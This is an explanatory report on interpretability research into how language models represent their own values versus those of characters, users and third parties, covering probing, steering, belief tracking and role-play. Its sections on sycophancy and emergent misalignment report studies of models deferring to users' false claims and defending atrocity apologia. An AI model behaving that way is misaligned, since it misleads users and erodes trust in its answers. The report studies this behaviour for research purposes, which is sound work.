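# Whether language models internally separate their own values from the values they attribute to others

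## What it means for a model to hold a value or to attribute one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a large amount of human writing, whose authors want very different things, and then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. The resulting chat model might recommend honesty to one user, write a liar's dialogue for another, and summarize a stranger's priorities for a third. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, have tools for finding out whether these tasks use the same internal mechanisms.

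Take loyalty, and four short prompts:

- "My old firm is in trouble and a rival has offered me a job. What would you do in my place?"
- "You are Marta, an engineer who has never deserted a colleague. A rival firm offers you a job. What do you tell them?"
- "Write a paragraph about Marta, an engineer who has never deserted a colleague, on the day a rival firm rings her."
- "Here is the speech my opponent gave in last night's debate. What does she care about most?"

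The word "loyalty" could appear in all four answers. When the user asks for advice, the model replies as the Assistant, the default persona that later training gives a chat model. A persona is any character the model can speak as. The model *endorses* loyalty if loyalty guides what it says and does as the Assistant. This working definition concerns conduct and assumes nothing about consciousness. One answer in favor of loyalty is not enough, because a value that guides conduct should also show when nobody has raised the subject, for instance in how the Assistant words a reference for an absent colleague.

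When the model answers in the first person as Marta, it engages in *enactment*, which means speaking as a character and expressing that character's values. The paragraph about Marta and the summary of the speech both require *attribution*, which means representing someone else as holding a value without speaking as them. The *owner* of a value is whoever the model represents as holding it. The owners in these examples are the Assistant, Marta (twice) and the debate opponent.

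Language models can keep track of who believes what in the text they write. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who is watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall together. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. Output like this shows that the network tracks the difference somehow, but learning how requires examining its internals.

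### Reading and changing activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the activation. The residual stream is the running version of this list, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an activation as a point in a high-dimensional space where certain directions correspond to meaningful properties. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length one, the dot product *v·h* measures how far *h* lies along *v*.

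To look for loyalty, a researcher collects texts that show loyal or disloyal conduct, records the model's activation vector *h* for each text at some layer and token, and fits a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression. In the simplest case, the probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for the loyal texts and negative for the disloyal ones. Its score on texts not used to fit it shows how well the property can be predicted from the activations.

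Two further methods change the network's activations while it runs. Steering replaces *h* with *h + αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength of the change and whether it is along *v* or opposite to it. Ablation replaces *h* with *h − (v·h)v*, which removes only the part of the activation that lies along *v*.

A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the same way, engine noise is a fair guide to a car's speed, but muffling the engine doesn't slow the car. Philosophers make a similar distinction on the representationalist view, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes as requiring that a belief or a desire involve an internal state that carries information and can also cause behaviour.

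A toy experiment by Andreas tested both whether information about an author's beliefs is present in a network's state and whether the network uses it. Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles of ten propositions each, written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas then trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict the text without author labels. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles 98% of the time, which shows that the information was present. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This suggests that the network uses the information,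 but the intervention replaced the entire state, so it does not show that the network uses the particular direction the probe found.

An older result that Andreas reviews is more direct evidence on this point, because the researchers measured and changed the same neuron. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron whose activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Setting that neuron to one extreme or the other made the network write glowing or scathing reviews.

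Even that would not show whose value it is. Suppose a push along a "loyalty" direction makes the Assistant advise people to stand by their old firms. The push may have strengthened a value that guides the Assistant, or it may have made loyal people a more likely topic, which then led to the advice. The evidence about the neuron in the review network leaves a similar question open, because each review has only one author to whom the sentiment could belong.

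### Three ways a network could record whose value it is

One possibility is that the network represents its own loyalty along one direction and other people's loyalty along another. If the two directions are at right angles, a probe trained to detect the Assistant's endorsement should do no better than chance on Marta, the fictional engineer. If they partly overlap, the probe's accuracy on Marta would fall between chance and its accuracy on the Assistant.

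Another possibility is that the model represents loyalty with the same direction whoever is loyal, and uses a different part of the activation, an owner marker, to represent who that is. A probe trained on the Assistant's loyalty should then also work on Marta, the user and the debate opponent, but telling them apart should require a second probe trained on the marker.

This arrangement gets more complicated when two owners appear at once. Suppose Marta is loyal and her brother is disloyal. If the network simply adds up "loyal", "disloyal", "Marta" and "brother" in one activation, the sum is the same as it would be if the brother were loyal and Marta disloyal. So the network needs some way to bind each value to its owner, perhaps by representing Marta's loyalty at the tokens that mention her. An experiment with only one value-holder per prompt cannot show whether the network binds values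 to owners. Prompts in which the Assistant's values conflict with a character's are therefore much more informative than prompts in which everyone agrees.

The last possibility is a speaker-relative arrangement, in which the network has one direction for the values of whoever is speaking and another for the values of the other party. The first direction represents the Assistant's values while the Assistant answers and the user's values while the user writes, just as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

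The three arrangements give different predictions for a probe trained on the Assistant's endorsement of loyalty, at tokens where the Assistant is speaking:

| Where the probe is tested | Separate directions | Shared direction with owner marker | Speaker-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model speaks as Marta | Fails, if the network files Marta under "others" | Works | Works |
| The model describes Marta in the third person | Fails | Works | Fails, except perhaps inside her quoted speech |
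| The user's values, at tokens of the Assistant's reply | Fails | Works | Fails |
| The user's values, at tokens the user wrote | Fails | Works | Works |

The last two rows are the useful comparison because the value's owner stays the same and only the speaker changes. An experimenter who tests only enactment cannot distinguish a shared direction from a speaker-relative one.

Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. A probe may transfer because it responds to the topic, so that any text about colleagues and sacrifice scores high whether or not anyone in it is loyal. Stories about disloyalty in nearly the same words can serve as a control. A probe may also fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to values, such as the difference in format between a novel and a chat. Steering helps with both problems, because if a direction learned from stories about Marta changes what the Assistant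 does, the overlap goes beyond vocabulary.

Beckmann and Butlin report a small experiment that bears on the speaker-relative arrangement. It uses Lu and colleagues' Assistant axis, the main direction along which a model's activations vary when it plays 275 different roles, with teacher and librarian near one end and ghost and demon near the other. Lu and colleagues had also written a conversation that gradually leads a model away from the Assistant and into claiming to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin ran this conversation on the open model Qwen 3 32B, once without steering and once with steering that held the model near the Assistant end of the axis only while it produced its own tokens. The two runs differed on those tokens, as expected, but were nearly identical on the user's tokens. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the network reuses the axis to model the user during user turns.

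A speaker-relative arrangement would look like this, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one conversation with one model, and the axis measures how Assistant-like a speaker is, which is not a value. The traces would also look the same if activations on the user's tokens only reflected the user's wording.

If the Assistant's profile is absent during the user's turn, something has to bring it back afterwards. In a follow-up, Beckmann and Butlin let the model drift into its claims of consciousness, then edited the stored activations of its own earlier turns, shifting them by about 15% along the axis in layers 32 to 47. When asked who it was, the unedited model answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model answered "language model" all ten times. So the network recovers its current persona at least partly from what it stored while generating its previous turn. Whose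 values a probe finds may therefore depend on where in the conversation it is applied.

### Whether the model has values of its own

All of this assumes that the Assistant's values are the model's own. Many people who think about language models would object, because the Assistant is itself a character that developers described and trained the network to play. Perhaps the Assistant is just another character the network plays, like Marta, and the phrase "the model's own values" refers to nothing.

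*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presents the best-known version of the objection, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with everything it said before, because it never settled on one. The paper argues that character works the same way, with the network keeping a range of possible characters open and narrowing it as the text grows. On this view, the characters can appear to have preferences, but the underlying simulator has none, not even simulated ones, and no authentic voice. The paper therefore describes a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down". Andreas reaches a similar conclusion from the training data.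 He argues that when the people who wrote a corpus contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe any given proposition, and that beliefs exist only for the individual agents it is modelling at the time.

Shanahan and colleagues restricted their argument to base models, which haven't yet had the training that produces the Assistant. They said it was unclear how that training would affect their picture, and that the line between simulator and character might start to break down. Shanahan's later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), went a little further and allowed that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role play and the real thing. Anthropic's persona selection model is the view that later training selects the Assistant from a repertoire of characters the network already has. This view still describes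 the network as playing characters, but it gives the Assistant a privileged place among them.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if one can usefully interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. He defines quasi-desires the same way and sets aside whether these are real beliefs and desires. The definition is deliberately undemanding, and in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat qualifies. He attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

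In a debate that *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts, Chalmers made a stronger claim about Anthropic's chat model: "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." A system realizes a character when it has the character's mental states instead of acting them out. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain that Chalmers ties the difference to stickiness, or how persistently the system stays in character. If it never drops the character, calling its behaviour role play adds no predictions to those we get by simply attributing beliefs and desires to it.

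People disagree about how sticky the Assistant has to be. Congdon points out that one prompt asking for a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, and doubts that anything so easy to invert deserves a psychological name. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised a different problem in the debate with Chalmers. A model will continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born, but it sounds odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. Anyone who says that it realizes the Assistant therefore has to explain what makes the Assistant different.

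*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the Assistant is a far better theory of what the system is. A network that models itself as Kennedy will find that it cannot sign a cheque or walk across a room, and that it is inexplicably fluent in every programming language. One that models itself as an AI assistant will encounter users and code interpreters, as it should expect. This seems to explain why the self-description "AI assistant" would stick, but it is hard to see how contact with a code interpreter would favour a loyal assistant over a disloyal one. The essay also concedes that developers chose many of the character's traits arbitrarily.

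Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity would own the values, and they leave three candidates open. The candidates differ in how they describe a conversation in which the Assistant shifts into another persona with different values. If the mind is the model as it runs in this one conversation, then one mind has changed its values. If the mind is only the stretch of the conversation in which a given persona is active, then one owner has been replaced by another. If the mind is the machinery inside the network that supports a given persona, then the new owner is the same individual that appears whenever other users bring out that persona. Beckmann and Butlin take the two persona-based answers seriously because they find coherent sets of values in personas. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends a further position, that the Assistant is only a fictional character generated by the model.

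Berger and Dung doubt that interpretability can settle this question, at least for now. If a researcher found an activation pattern that behaves just like a belief, someone who thinks the model has beliefs would say that this is one of them, while someone who thinks the model only plays characters would say that it represents the character's belief. Both theories predict the pattern, so finding it would not show which is right. The same problem would arise with a pattern that behaves like loyalty.

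We can study how a network represents values without settling the philosophical question, by comparing the Assistant with other characters. For example, does the network represent loyalty in the same way when the owner is the Assistant as when it is Marta speaking, Marta in a story, or the opponent in the debate? Someone who regards the Assistant as pure fiction can still ask this, which is why endorsement, as defined above, concerns the conduct of the default persona and not the convictions of something underneath it. Congdon's villain also becomes less of a problem. The stated values change because the prompt has changed the speaker, but the Assistant's values may still leave some trace in the activations while the villain talks. For factual beliefs, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that playing a role changes what a model says more than what it represents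 as true.

Some evidence also suggests that the Assistant is a natural reference point. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as each of 22 characters, including a librarian and a dragon, and then asked it, as each character and as the Assistant, whether it had written them. For characters far from the Assistant, such as the pirate, the best predictor of a "yes" was how much less surprising the text was to the model as that character than as the Assistant. When G. replaced the Assistant with other characters in this comparison, none worked as well overall. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant ranked among the top three of 23 candidates. The study covers only authorship in one model, its evidence is correlational, and the pattern disappears for characters close to the Assistant.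 Still, it suggests that later training has given the Assistant a special role among the characters, at least for this task.

Framing the question as a comparison of characters could entirely miss any values that belong to the network itself. Berger and Dung describe a version of the role-play view in which the network resembles a human actor, with aims of its own that it could pursue once it stopped playing a character. Such an actor's values would belong to neither the Assistant nor Marta.

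## How models separate a character's belief from the facts

Beliefs are easier to study than values because psychologists already have a test, the false-belief story, that separates what someone thinks from what is true. In these stories, a character misses a change that the reader sees. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave language models a story about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

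If Noor sees the swap, "almond milk" is the right answer both to what is in the pitcher and to what she thinks is in it, so a model that didn't track Noor would still answer both questions correctly. The right answers differ only in the version where she misses the swap.

### Reading two perspectives from one set of activations

Zhu and colleagues followed each version of the story with one of two statements, which gives four cases:

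| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor believes it | False, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor misses the swap | True, but Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

The researchers fed many such texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and recorded the last-token output of each attention head, a unit that performs attention within a layer. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether the protagonist believed it.

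Linear probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For the protagonist's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The table suggests why belief is harder to read. Whether the statement is true doesn't help predict whether Noor believes it unless you also know whether she saw the swap. A linear probe can't combine two separate facts in this way, so the heads that scored well probably already contained the combined result.

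Zhu and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by steering the best heads while the model answered two-choice questions about characters' beliefs. Without steering, Mistral was right on 95% of the stories where the character saw the change and 33% of those where the character missed it. The 33% is worse than guessing, so in those stories Mistral was mostly answering with the facts. Steering along the direction for "the protagonist believes this" did not help (30%). Steering towards "the protagonist believes this and it is false", a direction from a probe trained on all four cases at once, raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect.

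The share of scenarios in which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, which is good evidence that the direction matters for tracking beliefs. The evidence from a second model, DeepSeek-7B, is weaker. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which it got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering may have made DeepSeek more inclined to say that characters are mistaken, regardless of what they saw.

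Zhu and colleagues' experiment compares a character's belief with the narrator's account, neither of which belongs to the Assistant. Their probe reads a fact about a fictional pitcher within a story. They describe the all-knowing perspective as the model's own belief, which goes further than the experiment does.

### Whose belief has a probe found?

Zhu and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which statements were true and who believed them. Researchers would also like to read a model's knowledge on questions that no human can label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues proposed, tries to do this without labels. It turns each question *q* into two texts, *x⁺* ending in "yes" and *x⁻* ending in "no", and fits a probe *p* that gives each text a probability. If the probe is reading knowledge, the two probabilities should add up to one, and one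 of them should be close to zero. So CCS looks for the probe that minimizes, over all the questions,

[*p(x⁺)* − (1 − *p(x⁻)*)]² + [min(*p(x⁺)*, *p(x⁻)*)]²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many things besides knowledge pass this test. Let *h(q)* be any yes-or-no property of the question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, such as whether a character called Alice would answer yes. If a probe outputs *p(x⁺) = h(q)* and *p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)*, the first bracket becomes *h − h* and the second becomes the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, so both are zero. A probe for Alice's opinions therefore gets a perfect score, because her opinions are as consistent as the facts.

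Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added to each review a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and left the model to infer her next answer. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's answer for companies and the correct answer for everything else.

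Farquhar and colleagues point out that their film-review probe may register only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion. This explanation fits the capitalism version less well, because there Alice hasn't yet given an answer to match. In all these experiments, ordinary probes trained with correct labels still worked well. The activations therefore contained information about the truth, but the unsupervised methods picked out a more prominent feature.

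Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested labelled probes in a harder case, where the model itself gives false answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on only the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts.

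On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, the output of probes on the middle layers mostly still matched the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Some probes on later layers matched the model's false output instead, so whether a probe seems to find the truth or the character's answer can depend on the layer.

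Mallen and colleagues also found support for Farquhar's warning. CCS became worse at finding the truth when they mixed in a second point of view. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it only on Alice's easy ones, but 15% when they trained it on everyone's questions together.

Some of their prompts ask whether Bob thinks a city is a state capital, which tests what the model attributes to him. Others put Bob's name at the top and have the model answer, which is closer to playing Bob. Bob's errors also come from fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary role comes from a prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applies truth probes to ordinary roles, but lists as a limitation that these probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

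### How the network ties a belief to its holder

None of these probes explain how a network with several characters to keep track of retrieves the right belief for the right one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked this out for simple stories in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee" in roughly four steps:

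1. The network marks the order in which things appear. Bob and the jar get a "first" mark and Carla and the cup get a "second" mark, stored at their own tokens (layers 20 to 34).
2. It copies these marks to the tokens for the drinks. The activation at "coffee" now records that this is the second drink and that it goes with the second character and the second object (layers 33 to 38).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention compares them with the marks at earlier tokens, finds the match at "coffee", and brings back the mark for "second drink" but not yet the word (layers 34 to 52).
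4. Attention uses that mark to look back once more and fetch the word "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The best evidence for them comes from an experiment with two stories. The second story swapped the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers ran the model on this story, copied the activation at the last token, and pasted it into the run on the original story. If that activation contained the word, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the mark for "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The model output "beer" when they copied from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they copied from layers after 56.

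If the text adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model uses another lookback to give Carla information about what Bob did. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two characters allow several possibilities.

The mechanism would solve the problem of loyal Marta and her disloyal brother. The network can store each trait at its own token, along with a mark for the person who has it, instead of adding everything up in one activation. It might retrieve a person's emotion in the same way. These experiments show how the network links a belief to a character, but not how it handles a conflict between belief and fact. A character who didn't see the other one's drink has no belief about it, so the correct answer is "unknown".

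In a follow-up, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." ("Value" in their title means the content of a variable, here a colour.) They searched for a small part of the activation that controls the model's answer about Anna, meaning that swapping this part between two prompts also swaps the answers. The part they found controlled answers about reality almost as well, with 87 to 95% of its full effect in three models. So the network seems to use the same slot for the colour whether it is real or only believed.

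The model distinguishes belief from reality later, when it processes the question. Steele and colleagues took a component from a sentence describing someone's belief about a different object with a different colour, and inserted it at the last token of a question about the cup. The answer always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, never to the other object's colour. The component therefore makes the model report the character's belief, but doesn't encode a colour itself. A separate component, at nearly a right angle to this one, makes the model report reality. Removing the belief component from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero.

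This is, or closely resembles, the arrangement with a shared direction and an owner marker, though the evidence is limited to colours in template sentences and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one of the models, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause, but the part of the activation at that word that controls the answer did not distinguish between them. Someone relying on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the network separates belief from fact there.

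A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that the network handles paintings, hypotheticals and the past much as it handles beliefs. It also found that a model's reports and inferences can depend on different parts of the activation. If this carries over to values, an edit could change a model's description of Marta's values without changing its predictions of what she will do.

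### When the user holds the belief

Models are worse at acknowledging a user's false beliefs than a character's. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested whether models can confirm that someone holds a belief when the belief is false. If a user says "I believe that *p*" and then asks whether they believe it, the correct answer is yes, whether or not *p* is true, but models often treated the statement as an error to correct. When the prompt said that James believed the same thing, they more often confirmed that he did.

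When a user states a false belief in the first person, it can also distort the model's answer about the facts. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters each and added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, but less often when the prompt said "They believe" instead of "I believe".

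In *Belief in the Machine*, the facts interfere with models' answers about what the user believes. Wang's experiments show the reverse, with the user's belief interfering with answers about the facts. Both errors are worse when the belief is stated in the first person than when it is attributed to someone else. One explanation is that models separate the user's perspective from the facts less cleanly than they do a third party's. Another is that chat training teaches models to correct or go along with whatever a user asserts, while a statement about what James believes doesn't call for either response.

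In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy using science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user has stated a wrong opinion. They copied the activation at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see when this would restore the correct answer. Copying began to help at around layer 12, but a control with no opinion in the prompt showed that the model doesn't select its answer until layer 17. So the user's opinion reaches the last token well before the model selects an answer, and then biases the selection.

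A small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could decode the user's answer but largely not the correct one. Switching off a few of them removed most of the model's deference to the user and hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary questions. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it, so they aren't just copying a word. When the user asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of these seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

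The network therefore represents the user's opinion for a while before adopting it. Chen and colleagues tested only the user's opinions, so these heads might respond to anyone's.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same false claims to different sources in prompts for GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. The models agreed with a claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an expert, reference work or lookup table. The results changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. In open models, zeroing out a small set of weights that supports deference to users also made the models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Deference to users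 seems to come from a general mechanism for taking in claims, which gives the user's claims too much weight.

### From beliefs to values

Every experiment so far depends on the researcher knowing the facts. Noor's belief is false because the pitcher contains almond milk, and Bob's sums are arithmetically wrong. In a story where Marta the engineer values loyalty above a better salary, a model can still be right or wrong about what she values, but there is no comparable fact to check the value itself against. Even if you think some values are objectively correct, nobody has an agreed set of labels for training a probe.

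The Assistant's own choices are the natural substitute for the facts in the table about Noor, and Marta's choices would replace Noor's beliefs. A researcher could give the model job offers and similar dilemmas many times, in fresh conversations where nobody mentions loyalty, and record which option the Assistant recommends. The experiment would need cases where Marta and the Assistant agree and cases where they differ. Steele and colleagues found that models usually gave the real colour when a question mentioned neither Anna's belief nor reality. A researcher could adapt that test by asking "Which job is better?" after a story about Marta and checking whether the model gives Marta's answer or the Assistant's usual one.

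But the Assistant's choices are a weaker standard than the facts for testing a probe. Mallen and colleagues could tell a probe for truth from a probe for the model's next answer because the correct sum stays the same whoever is speaking. This report defines the Assistant's values by how the model behaves as the Assistant. Suppose a probe trained on the Assistant's choices still gives the Assistant's answer while the model speaks as a ruthless character. The probe may have found values that the model retains while playing the role, or it may have found what most people would approve of, and the two will often match. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to test cases where the Assistant's values differ from what most people would approve of.

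Deference is also harder to interpret for values than for beliefs. A model that adopts a user's false belief has made a mistake, but it should take the user's love of quiet places into account when planning their holiday. It can do this without the Assistant coming to share that preference. To show that the Assistant had adopted the user's values, a researcher would have to find them in its advice to someone else.

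Models may not defer to users on matters of opinion in the same way as on matters of fact. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect both kinds of deference and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual questions scored 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual probe scored 0.61 on opinions and the opinion probe scored 0.92. Chen and colleagues studied facts in the same Llama model, so their findings may not apply to how it handles users' opinions, let alone their values.

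Perhaps the biggest difference is where the information comes from. In the stories about Carla's coffee and Anna's cup, the answer is in the prompt, and the network can look back to it. A lookback could also retrieve Marta's loyalty, which is in the prompt too. The Assistant's loyalty usually comes from training instead, so a fresh conversation may have no earlier token to look back to. The quirky models are a closer parallel in this respect, because the correct sum isn't in Bob's prompt either and the network has to work it out from what it learned in training.

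## What a model represents as true while it plays a part

In the stories about Noor and Anna, a model has to keep track of somebody else's mistake, but in role play it has to make the mistake itself, in the first person. A chat model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that physicists no longer believe in. As the Assistant, the same model will say that the aether doesn't exist. Does anything inside the network still mark the claim as false while the model speaks as Darwin?

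Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, playing a character barely changed the reading of a truth probe, while in the other, a few turns of conversation reversed it. Both compare playing a part with the Assistant's ordinary behaviour, and both deal almost entirely with facts. They still matter for values, because a role that could overwrite what the network represents as true might well overwrite the Assistant's values too.

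### Historical characters and their mistakes

Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black, who wrote *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical characters because their errors are on record. It is hard to say what Voldemort takes to be true, but fairly easy to say what Darwin got wrong. For each of 15 characters, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, they had a language model write statements of four kinds. Darwin's set included these:

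| | Darwin would agree | Darwin would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The top row is the main test. Both statements in it are false, so a probe that measures only truth should score them alike, whichever character the model plays. If playing Darwin changes what the network represents as true, the score for the aether statement should rise relative to the score for the statement that the Sun orbits the Earth.

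The researchers used several methods to make two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play these characters. Some runs used only a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Others showed the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character, so the model had to infer the identity. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on in-character replies to 300 general questions. They also used Open Character Training, a more extensive procedure that other researchers designed to instil a lasting character.

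For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice. These models weren't playing a historical figure, so the test statements were other kinds of falsehoods, such as Holocaust denial and praise for Stalin.

The researchers trained the truth probe on plain true and false sentences, outside any chat. They then applied it to statements in the user's turn of a chat. They scaled its readings so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The main results for Llama were:

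| Training | Shift of the model's falsehoods towards "true" | Falsehoods it defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

For the last column, the researchers had the model state a falsehood, told it that many experts disagree, and checked whether it maintained the claim. The model fine-tuned as Darwin asserted that the aether carries light but, when challenged, said it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. A misaligned model that had called Pol Pot's evacuation of cities reasonable repeated its claim.

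The Darwin character may have backed down because the researchers' description of him called him modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, which weakens his retreat as evidence. But of the statements they would have agreed with, the fine-tuned characters stood by 65% of the true ones and only 14% of the false ones. A character should be about equally sure of both, so modesty can't explain the whole pattern. The difference probably comes from information in the network that the character lacks.

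The high defence rates in the other two rows are also hard to interpret. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief, and a model that persistently role-played a belief would defend it too. The misaligned models also defended false statements of every kind at high rates, including simple errors about geography. They may tend to defend false claims in general, though not everything they say, since the misaligned Llama defended only 35% of true statements.

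### How much the truth reading moves

The three shifts in the table don't all measure the same thing. The figure for character training is a difference between the two kinds of falsehood in the top row, measured at layer 30. The figure for emergent misalignment is the rise in the score of falsehoods about atrocities, measured at layer 56. The layer matters because, in chat format, the original probe still ranks true statements above false ones at layer 56 but does no better than chance between layers 24 and 30.

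At layer 56, character training produces a shift of +0.201, which is much closer to the figure for emergent misalignment. This measurement uses a probe retrained on the character-trained model. The shift falls to +0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and rises to +0.39 with the original probe direction and a new scale. The misalignment result is more robust, since it grows to around +0.5 with the original probe and scale. So emergent misalignment does seem to change what the network represents as true, but how far deep character training does the same depends on the choice of probe and scale.

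The amount of training doesn't explain why the misaligned model defends false claims more often than a model fine-tuned on an ordinary persona. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's speech, and it defended 3% of her mistaken beliefs. The misaligned model, trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice, defended 46% of its falsehoods.

Under the lighter methods, playing a character lowered the probe's score for every kind of statement, including true ones, but lowered it least for falsehoods the character would have believed. In Llama, this smaller drop appeared for all 15 characters under both a system prompt and persona fine-tuning. Some of the effect had little to do with the character, since biographical facts about the wrong people produced an effect about three quarters as large as the right biography did, and encyclopedia facts produced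 one more than a third as large. In Qwen, only the right biography had a positive effect.

If the network had really adopted Darwin's view of the world, it should also have treated continental drift as less true. The lighter methods had no such effect on truths the characters would have rejected. Open Character Training did have this effect, most clearly in Llama, and models trained this way also denied modern truths more often.

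### Agreement and truth as separate directions

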